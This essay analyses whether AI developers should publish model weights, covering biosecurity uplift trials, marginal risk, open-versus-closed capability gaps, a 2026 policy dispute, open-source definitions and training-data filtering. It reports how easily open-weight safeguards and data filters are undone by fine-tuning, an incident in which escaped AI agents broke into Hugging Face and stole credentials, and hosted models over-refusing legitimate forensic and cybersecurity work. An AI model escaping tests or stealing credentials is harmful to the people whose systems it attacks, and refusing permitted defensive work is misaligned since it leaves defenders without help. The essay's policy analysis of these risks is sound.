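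A company can honestly believe that a model is dangerous and also profit from withholding it. Safety decisions that work against the company's commercial interests help separate the two motives. When Anthropic sends a paying customer's biology question to an earlier model, it makes its product worse for that customer. In Meta's tests, its assistant in default mode refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity requests, compared with 11.0% for Muse Spark without the added protections. Companies may accept these drawbacks partly to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, but they don't gain sales from them.

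A comparison with models that people can already download would also help, and Meta's report includes one on tests of the difficult steps in preparing a chemical or biological attack. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical tests, and the best of three unnamed open models scored 53.3. On the biological tests, however, that open model scored 56.3 and Muse Spark 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an attack. Wang emphasised the biological risk, so these scores weaken the case that publishing Muse Spark would have added much danger. But Meta tested Muse Spark with its refusal training in place, and an attacker who removed that training might have got more from it.

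The timing of a release is harder to interpret, because safety and commercial motives can lead to the same date. Suppose a developer withholds a model's weights in April and releases them in October, after a rival has released the weights of an equally capable model. The developer could say that the release now adds little risk, since attackers can already use the rival's model. A sceptic could say that the developer released the weights because keeping them secret no longer made money.

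A developer could make its safety reason easier to check by announcing which test scores would lead it to withhold weights before it knew how the model would do. If it later changed its mind, it could publish the new result that persuaded it. It could also let an outside group test a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, and ask the group whether the weights would be safe to publish. The most convincing evidence would be a developer publishing or withholding a model against its own commercial interest.

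## What does the evidence say about the risk of publishing weights?

Developers' tests mostly measure what a model can answer or do. A high score supports the conclusion that publishing the weights would lead to attacks only if two other things are true, and people who argue about published weights often overlook them. First, the model would have to make a real person more capable. A model can describe how to grow a virus without being much use to someone with no laboratory experience. Second, the weights would have to offer attackers something they can't already get from models on Hugging Face. There is plenty of evidence about what models can do, much less about how far they help people, and hardly any about what publishing one more set of weights would add.

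### What the models know

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests leading models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now do better than experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that newer models score so well on many test questions that those questions no longer reveal anything about what the models can do. The recent gains were mostly on difficult questions that, in theory, matter for real-world risk, but a correct answer doesn't establish that the model could help anyone make a weapon.

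Models are also learning to operate specialist software. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) could begin to use biological software tools. This could let people with less expertise use them. But starting a program is much easier than designing something dangerous with it, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing directly for design ability.

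### Novices in a real laboratory

Hardly anyone has tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial so far, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

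Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

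The AI companies' safety filters were switched off, so in that respect the participants were more like people running downloaded weights than ordinary chatbot users.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), an uplift ratio of 0.79. With only nine successes in total, chance could easily account for the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

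Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish the whole sequence. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The trial contradicts the 27% prediction, but it can't rule out that AI doubled a very small chance of success, because the researchers calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

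The AI group did better on individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the other group, of which 55.3% succeeded. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

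The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question.

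A real attacker would face difficulties that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But an attacker might also be more skilled than the participants and would have access to newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already disputed the idea that hands-on knowledge is a serious barrier. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, although this is supposed to require skills learned from a mentor. But very few novices in either group could complete the sequence of steps that ends with a virus.

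### RAND's study of open-weight models

The models in the trial were all closed, but Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. In an interview with RAND, she said the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of the leading models. Her team also found the safeguards easy to remove. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, another team could bypass the protections on all 21 popular open-weight models it tested.

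Guerra said that getting information from a model is "one small step", because an attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She did not say that the models would enable an attack, and she told Axios that most dangerous thresholds in biology "have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Her study is evidence that open-weight models have the knowledge and that their safeguards are weak, but it didn't measure how much the models would help an attacker.

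Developers have done little to fill this gap. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to published weights and reviews 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. Only one family was evaluated with all four practices, and most were evaluated with none. A developer that reports no serious problem with its published weights may therefore not have looked for one.

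### What publication adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond the harm people can already do with other available models and tools. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into the computers of small dental practices, and a developer that already offers a new model as a hosted service is deciding whether to publish its weights.

| What the attackers can use | Successful break-ins a year |
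|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools | 40 |
| The above, plus models anyone can already download | 70 |
| The above, plus the new model's hosted version, for those who get past its filters | 80 |
| The above, plus the new model's weights | 100 |

The marginal risk of publishing the weights is 100 minus 80, or 20 break-ins a year. An opponent of publication who cites the 60 break-ins caused by AI is including some that would happen even if the weights were withheld. Supporters ignore the 20 additional break-ins if they conclude that publication adds nothing because attackers already have AI.

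Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, that is, a lower row of the table with the top one. To estimate the marginal risk of publishing new weights, researchers would need to give one group the new model without safeguards and the comparison group the best models already available for download, plus the new model's ordinary hosted version if it had one.

The risk of publishing weights depends on how much harm each successful misuse would do. Twenty more break-ins at dental practices would be expensive and distressing, but a tiny increase in the chance of a pandemic could be far worse. A developer could therefore have good reason to withhold its weights even if it expects them to increase that chance very little.

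Each release also changes the starting point for the next one. After the developer in the example publishes, the comparison figure is 100, so a rival whose model would raise it to 115 can say that its release adds only 15. OpenAI's researchers warned about this problem when they tested gpt-oss, and it can arise even if every developer calculates honestly.

### How long withholding lasts

If another developer publishes comparable weights six months later, withholding the weights in the example prevents 10 of the year's 20 break-ins. The value of withholding therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

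In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a test on a simulated company network, models had to complete a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

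AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated network also had no defenders. AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also says that its results support no conclusions about other abilities, so the figure of four to seven months can't be applied to biology.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a general index of ability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap that AISI measured had narrowed, but AISI tested only cyber abilities and compared different models over different dates.

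The four-month estimate may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones whose questions developers can't easily train for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch AI's index, open-weight models would be closer to eight months behind.

An average also hides sudden jumps. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, improved on earlier models' cyber abilities so much that AISI would not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems. A developer whose model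 has just made such a jump could gain more than the usual few months by withholding its weights.

Open-weight models do catch up over a longer period. GPT-5 scored highest on Epoch AI's index among the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released with open weights eight months after GPT-5, scored slightly higher. The index doesn't specifically measure how well models help with laboratory work, but people can now download models that are about as capable overall as the ones the trial's novices used.

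The length of the delay also depends on developers' choices. If each one publishes because it expects its rivals to publish soon, they can all release a dangerous ability that none would have released alone. Closed developers can also shorten the delay by accident, because rivals can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation.

### When a delay is worth having

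AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. How much this helps depends on whether the defenders use the time.

In the dental example, software makers might use the hosted model during the six months to find and repair the flaws that most of the break-ins rely on. When comparable weights appear, break-ins might then rise from 80 to 85 a year instead of 100. The delay would have prevented 10 break-ins in the first six months and would prevent 15 more in each later year, until attackers found new methods. Without repairs, it would have prevented only the first 10. Dental practices that never install updates would gain nothing after the six months, even if the flaws were repaired.

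Companies that make synthetic DNA could tighten their checks on customers in a few months, but a country would need years to develop and stockpile vaccines against several unfamiliar viruses. A short delay can therefore be worthwhile for the DNA checks, even though it is too short for the vaccines.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. A hospital can't run the model on its own machines, researchers can't examine it, and small companies may pay more. AISI paid about $85 for a long network test with Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that the same test would cost $46 and $1.19 with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro respectively. If a model would add almost nothing to what attackers can do, avoiding these drawbacks is reason enough to publish it.

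Some people think the benefits of publishing weights could outweigh even a very large harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its very uncertain guess is that they would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. It still concludes that the benefits would be greater, because open-weight models would reduce larger risks later on, above all the risk of people losing control of AI. Its author would not actively campaign for such releases, given the deaths. Both the deaths and the later benefit are guesses, but the benefit is much more speculative.

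### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a public dispute over these questions. The model performed nearly as well as leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

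On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on its website. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes banning them. It argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent teams will find more weaknesses than one company can. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

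Dario Amodei did not sign. He replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic, the company he runs, saying that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

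He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological attacks and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups.

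Neither side wants to ban open-weight models as a category. The letter's signatories ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. Amodei wants the tests to happen before any harm occurs, but he doesn't explain in his post what should happen to a model that fails. If a government could stop its release, failing the test would amount to a ban on publishing that model, and some signatories would probably object.

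Testing also faces practical obstacles. Amodei says it would have to be global to work, and the Chinese government would have to agree to it. The United States has begun a voluntary review of AI models, but MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently excludes open-weight models.

Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from limits on distillation and on Chinese competitors. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can profit when more organisations run their own models. These interests are a reason to check both arguments, but they don't show which is right.

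Amodei also disagrees with the letter about safeguards. According to the letter, outside researchers will examine open-weight models and develop better protections for them. Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of an earlier US government report, partly supports both views. Experiments on open weights can help researchers prepare for unfamiliar attacks, but they can also reveal ways to attack closed models with the same weaknesses. Since attackers can ignore any later fix to public weights, the research is likely to help protect hosted models and future releases more than weights that are already public.

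### Does broad access help computer defenders?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published a week before the letter, supports the letter's argument about defenders. It describes how an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 actions.

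Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with closed models from commercial providers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Claude Fable as examples of the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

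*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a newsletter article, blames excessive guardrails and credits the open model, GLM-5.2, with helping the defence. That is fair, but the attack did not depend on open weights. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a test, so keeping their weights private did not prevent the break-in. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models but could still read the log, so defenders who need a model they can run themselves may not need the newest one.

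A provider could fix part of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its credentials to another company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it complied with requests, and it is useful to attackers for the same reason. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

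Defenders have some advantages in computer security. A company can search its own software for flaws with full access to the code, and can send every customer a fix within days of making it. But an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Broad access is therefore likely to help organisations with competent security teams, and may hurt those that run old software with nobody to maintain it. The letter's claim is plausible for cybersecurity, but one successful investigation can't show that defenders gain more overall.

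### Does it help defenders against biological attacks?

The letter mentions only cybersecurity when it says that defenders need comparable models. Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could let people use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

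His claim about the defence is well supported. Even if a model suggested a good vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. His claim about the attack is a forecast about future models. In Hong and colleagues' trial, most novices failed to complete the steps for making even a harmless virus, and Guerra's list of obstacles suggests that a weapon would be harder still. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and a contagious virus then spreads by itself, while defenders may have to protect hundreds of millions of people.

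Defenders in biology also need published weights less. Almost every organisation with a computer has to defend it, so a developer could never vet them all. Far fewer organisations make vaccines, screen orders for synthetic DNA or watch for outbreaks, and a developer could give many of them access individually. Guerra favours this kind of managed access and points out that researchers already use it for sensitive data on human genomes. It would probably exclude some legitimate laboratories, especially small ones in countries where the developer has no contacts.

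Keeping weights private would not stop every attacker. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop someone acting alone but would not slow a sophisticated state with a biological weapons programme. Her team's strategy also includes DNA screening, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace who was behind it.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Such tests can measure how much a model helps attackers, but they would also have to measure how much it helps defenders, such as how much sooner a public health laboratory could identify an unfamiliar virus. Neither the letter nor Amodei's post cites a measurement of the benefit to defenders.

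## Does withholding weights contradict an open-source definition?

Suppose a company tests a new model, decides that it would help people attack hospital computers, and keeps the weights on its own servers. This doesn't contradict the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), because the definition doesn't require anyone to release a model. It only covers what a developer must release, and on what terms, before it can call a system open source.

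If a company withholds a model's weights, the model isn't open source, because outsiders can't study, modify or share it. The company doesn't violate the open-source definition if it accurately calls the model private or a hosted service. It would violate the definition only by advertising the model as open source, and it could correct that by changing the advertisement. Similarly, a baker doesn't violate a standard for organic bread by using ordinary flour or by no longer selling bread, but only by labelling ordinary bread "organic".

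A release of weights with a list of banned uses fails the open-source definition because people may not use the model for any purpose. The developer may have been just as worried about misuse as a company that withholds its weights. Neither can call its model open source, but the developer that published has also given up most of its control over the model.

Anyone who thinks the company should have published its weights therefore needs a reason from outside the definition, such as the good that hospitals or researchers could have done with them. The company also needs an outside reason for withholding them, because breaking no rule doesn't show that the decision was wise.

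A government or funder can make a definition of openness binding by writing it into its rules. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that definitions of AI openness are not neutral, because they influence regulation, liability and institutional incentives. Participants in the workshop it describes proposed laws compelling companies to open their models. They also proposed making openness the norm for publicly funded systems, with narrow exceptions where it could endanger vulnerable groups. If a city adopted such a rule and used the OSAID to define openness, a supplier that withheld its weights could lose the contract. The duty to release them would come from the city's rule, though, and the city could exempt dangerous models without changing the definition.

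### Do people have a right to the model?

This argument can seem too legalistic. People wrote the definitions because they believed users deserved certain freedoms. Withholding a model denies people those freedoms more completely than banning a dozen uses does, so it seems odd to fault only the developer that published its model.

The Free Software Foundation makes the stronger moral claim, that nonfree software is wrong in itself, but this claim is about how developers treat their users. Its guide to categories of software says it isn't generally wrong to write a program and never release it. The foundation accepts that a program might be so useful that withholding it would treat humanity badly, but thinks most programs aren't that important. A company that trained a model, found it dangerous and never released it would have no users to mistreat.

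People who use a hosted model are its users even though they never receive a copy. Stallman objects to services that do a person's computing on somebody else's server, because the person can't control the program. By the Free Software Foundation's principles, then, a company that sells access to a chatbot and keeps the weights is treating its users badly, whether or not it calls the model "free" or "open source".

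The foundation's exception for very useful programs is more awkward for AI developers than for most programmers, because a model that could speed up the search for new drugs is more likely to qualify than a text editor. However, the exception depends on the harm that withholding a program would do to humanity, so the harm from releasing it should presumably count as well. If the same model could help someone start a pandemic, the exception doesn't settle whether the developer should release it.

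The Open Source Initiative makes a weaker claim. In the preamble to the OSAID, it says society needs these freedoms in AI so that people can enjoy the benefits open source brought to software, including autonomy, transparency and easier collaboration. Someone could agree with this and still think that publishing a particular model would do more harm than good. The initiative left ethical questions out of scope in its early draft.

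Supporters of openness disagree about this. Smith and colleagues found that some proposals from their workshop treated openness as an end in itself and others as a means to goals such as accountability or the public good. Some made it compulsory, while others made it depend on the circumstances. The organisers chose not to seek consensus, and they mostly inferred the disagreements from proposals that were hard to reconcile, so the paper doesn't show how many people held each view.

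Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat openness as a means to other goals. They want developers to publish the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be kept under control. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so untested advanced models stay private. They don't propose this rule for every small translation model, where it would be unreasonable. They point out that some of the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and that the risks differed accordingly.

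The moral objection therefore has some force, especially against hosted services and for people who share the foundation's principles. It gives a developer a reason to publish, which the developer has to weigh against the danger, but it doesn't make withholding a breach of the definition.

### Delayed releases and gated downloads

If a developer plans to publish a model in six months, the model isn't open source yet. The OSAID has no deadline, so the developer can call the model open source once it has published everything on suitable terms. Until then, it can say that it plans an open-source release.

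The definition also doesn't cover what the developer should do during the delay. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for governing this embargo period when people could misuse a biological model. It recommends that tests during the embargo account for abilities a model could plausibly gain from additional biological data. Otherwise a developer might test a model in March and find it harmless, even though a user with a private collection of virus measurements might make it much more capable in September.

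A gated download fails the OSAID even if the files have an open licence, because people have to ask for permission. The licence also lets any approved recipient republish the files. If a developer sends the weights to 200 approved laboratories under the Apache 2.0 licence, with no other agreement, and one laboratory posts them on a public website, anybody can download them without asking. The developer could prevent this only by forbidding recipients to share the weights, and then the release would fail the Free Software Definition too.

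### A usage policy beside an open licence

Some developers publish a model under a permissive licence and put their expectations in a separate document. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, are available under Apache 2.0 and a gpt-oss usage policy, according to their model card. The licence permits any use. The policy is only a couple of sentences long and has no list of banned uses. It expresses OpenAI's hope that people will use the models safely, responsibly and democratically, and says that anyone who uses them agrees to comply with applicable law.

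OpenAI worded the part of its policy about obeying the law as an agreement and put the policy alongside the weights, so users have better notice of it than of Alibaba's policy for Qwen. But Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permission irrevocably, and its conditions, such as keeping the copyright notices, don't include obeying OpenAI's policy. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that a user who broke the law had lost the right to use the weights. It might be able to sue over a broken promise if a court decided that using the model counted as agreeing to the policy.

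Whether OpenAI's usage policy binds gpt-oss users matters very little, because people have to obey the law anyway. It could matter to a journalist who uses gpt-oss to edit an article criticising the government in a country where that is a crime. Under the licence alone, she would only have broken her country's law. If the policy binds her, she has also broken a promise to an American company to obey that law. OpenAI is very unlikely to sue her, but cases like this are why the Free Software Foundation won't let a licence make obeying export controls a condition of use.

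A binding policy with a list of banned uses would disqualify a model under the OSAID even if the licence were Apache 2.0, because the definition applies to all the terms on which a developer makes a system available. If it covered only the licence, any developer could get round it by moving its bans to a second file. A policy that only asks people to behave well takes away no freedom. OpenAI's policy falls between the two but is much closer to a request.

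gpt-oss wouldn't qualify as open source under the OSAID even without the policy, because OpenAI didn't publish the training code or a detailed description of the data. OpenAI accurately calls the models open-weight.

### Six ways to handle a dangerous model

Suppose a company trains a large language model and tests it with the safeguards off. Novices who use it complete harmless laboratory exercises three times as often as novices who have only a search engine, which crosses the company's threshold for biological uplift. (The one large trial with real models found no such effect on the complete sequence of tasks.) Three kinds of people might misuse the model: an untrained amateur with a grudge, a biologist with a university job, and the staff of a state weapons programme.

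| The company's choice | What users lose | Who is hindered most | Who could still misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Freedom to study, modify and share, and to use the model in ways the company forbids | The amateur | A biologist who hides the purpose, or a state that steals the weights |
| Hosted service for vetted users only | The same, and most people can't use it at all | The amateur, and a biologist with no good reason for access | A biologist who passes the checks, or a state that steals the weights |
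| Gated download | Usually the freedom to share, for approved users, and all four freedoms for everyone else | The amateur, until a copy leaks | An approved biologist, and anyone at all after a leak |
| Download under a RAIL licence | Freedom to use the model for any purpose | Companies and institutions that obey licences | All three |
| Unrestricted download after removing dangerous training data | Nothing | The amateur | A biologist or state that can supply what is missing |
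| Code and data information without weights | All four freedoms for the trained model, but none for the code | The amateur and the biologist, who can't afford the training | A state |

If the company hosted the model, its filters would probably stop an amateur who asked directly for help with a weapon. A biologist could split the work into questions that each look innocent, but the company might notice the pattern over several weeks. If the company gave approved biologists the weights instead, it would no longer see their questions.

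The RAIL licence is the worst option for this model because the company would give up both the open-source label and its control over the weights, and the licence would hardly deter any of the three misusers. Even states may ignore such terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

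The effect of publishing the code without the weights depends on the cost of training. Few people could afford to rebuild a leading language model, but a university laboratory might be able to retrain a small, specialised biology model quite cheaply, and withholding those weights would not hinder a trained biologist much. In either case the company could call the code open source, but it could not call the model open source.

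Removing the dangerous data before training is the only choice in the table that hinders a misuser without taking a freedom away from anyone. The OSAID doesn't require a model to be good at any particular subject, so a developer can leave out virology data. But users must be free to modify the model, so they can also train it on what the developer left out.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering text about biological threats out of training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers searched the text for keywords related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, during the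 final stage of training, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents, and the researchers restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

They then tested the models with harmless questions, as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the standard test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In another version, the models judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

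Next, the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Filtering still limited the models' knowledge after 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as safeguards added after training lasted. The filtered models also still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the safeguards added after training. Many users fine-tune published weights for innocent reasons and could disable a model's protections by accident.

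An important weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use a passage containing the answer if given one. An additional safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. The biologist in the example, who has the relevant papers and can understand them, would therefore gain much more from a filtered model than the amateur would.

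O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is very much, because anyone who can run 100 can run more at little extra cost. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. The harmless test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to create, according to their creators. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) later estimated that the computing for one such attack would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data and knew how to fine-tune a model. Together, the figures suggest that the protection comes mostly from the attacker's lack of data and skill, so it is much more reassuring against amateurs than against states.

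The models were also small, worked only with text and were far less capable than the leading ones. The study can't rule out that a stronger model could work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Filtering training data seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. If so, filtering can't replace a licence's ban on harassment.

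The company in the example also discovered the danger only after training, so to remove the data it would have to train the model again, perhaps at full cost. Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique that could avoid this. The developer trains the model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the weights, then cuts that part out of the version it publishes and keeps the complete version for trusted users. As with removing the data, the developer has to choose this method before training, but it needs to train only once.

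### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2, a well-known open model, already has a gap of this kind. It predicts and generates DNA sequences, much as a language model does with text. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* calls it "fully open source" because the institute shares the training data, code and weights. For safety reasons, the developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, which could be useful for treating antibiotic-resistant infections.

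Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update published a year after the model's release, reports that the exclusion made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. When the developers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". The model evidently remained useful for other work. People have downloaded it more than 100,000 times, and it has helped researchers study Alzheimer's disease and design viruses that kill bacteria.

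In a later test, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that further training could restore some of the missing predictive ability. The paper also warned that weakening such models could slow work on vaccines.

Nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 that included the missing viruses, so nobody could tell how much ability the exclusion had removed or how much the further training had restored. Maiwald and colleagues worked around this by training smaller protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data, and comparing each pair.

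Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse with viruses and hardly affected their other abilities. The difference on viral proteins grew with the size of the model. From the smallest model to the largest, the ordinary version became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while the filtered version improved only 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered version improved 99% as much as the ordinary one.

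However, the researchers could restore nearly all of the lost performance by training the filtered models on the missing proteins. The computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much bigger models, but most biological models are fairly small. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, so getting the data was not an obstacle either.

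These tests measured how well the models predict the properties of proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows how to estimate the risk of harm from such scores. They also trained each model only once and used a single design. Still, their results suggest that an exclusion like Evo 2's mainly affects people who use the model as released, because a biologist who knows how to train models could undo it.

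Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. Controlling the data looks promising where it is still possible, because their models didn't readily learn about one family of viruses from the others. If a laboratory produced new and dangerous measurements and shared them only with researchers it had vetted, a published model trained without them would probably stay weaker on that subject. It is too late to control sequences that have been in public databases for years.

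Before the company in the example publishes a filtered model, it should therefore attack the model as a capable misuser would, by fine-tuning it on the material that was filtered out and giving it the relevant papers. If the model stays below the threshold under this attack, the company can publish the weights without restrictions and, if it also meets the requirements on code and data, call the model open source. If the model crosses the threshold again, the company has good reason to keep the weights on its servers and offer a hosted service that reserves the most hazardous abilities for vetted users.

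## What can a shared openness standard settle?

People who might use a dangerous model need to know what they are getting, whether its developer hosts it, filters its training data or publishes it with a list of banned uses. They can't learn this from the word "open". At a meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7's digital and technology ministers approved a document meant to fix this, the *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*, which names four kinds of release.

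### How the ministers arrived at their labels

France held the G7 presidency. The Open Source Initiative (2026) describes a three-month partnership in which its staff helped draft the Vision and took part in negotiations online and in Paris. Its executive director, Duane O'Brien, presented the work to the ministers, who welcomed the initiative's contribution in their declaration. In a French statement reposted on the Open Source Initiative's *G7 France* (2026) page, the presidency wrote that it had also negotiated the text with the OECD.

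The ministers took a good deal from the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), but they allow developers fewer reasons for withholding training data. The Open Source Initiative, which had published the OSAID 19 months earlier, helped write the ministers' text. The ministers still treated the OSAID as one of several proposals, and wrote that the meaning of open-source AI "remains contested" and that there were no commonly accepted definitions.

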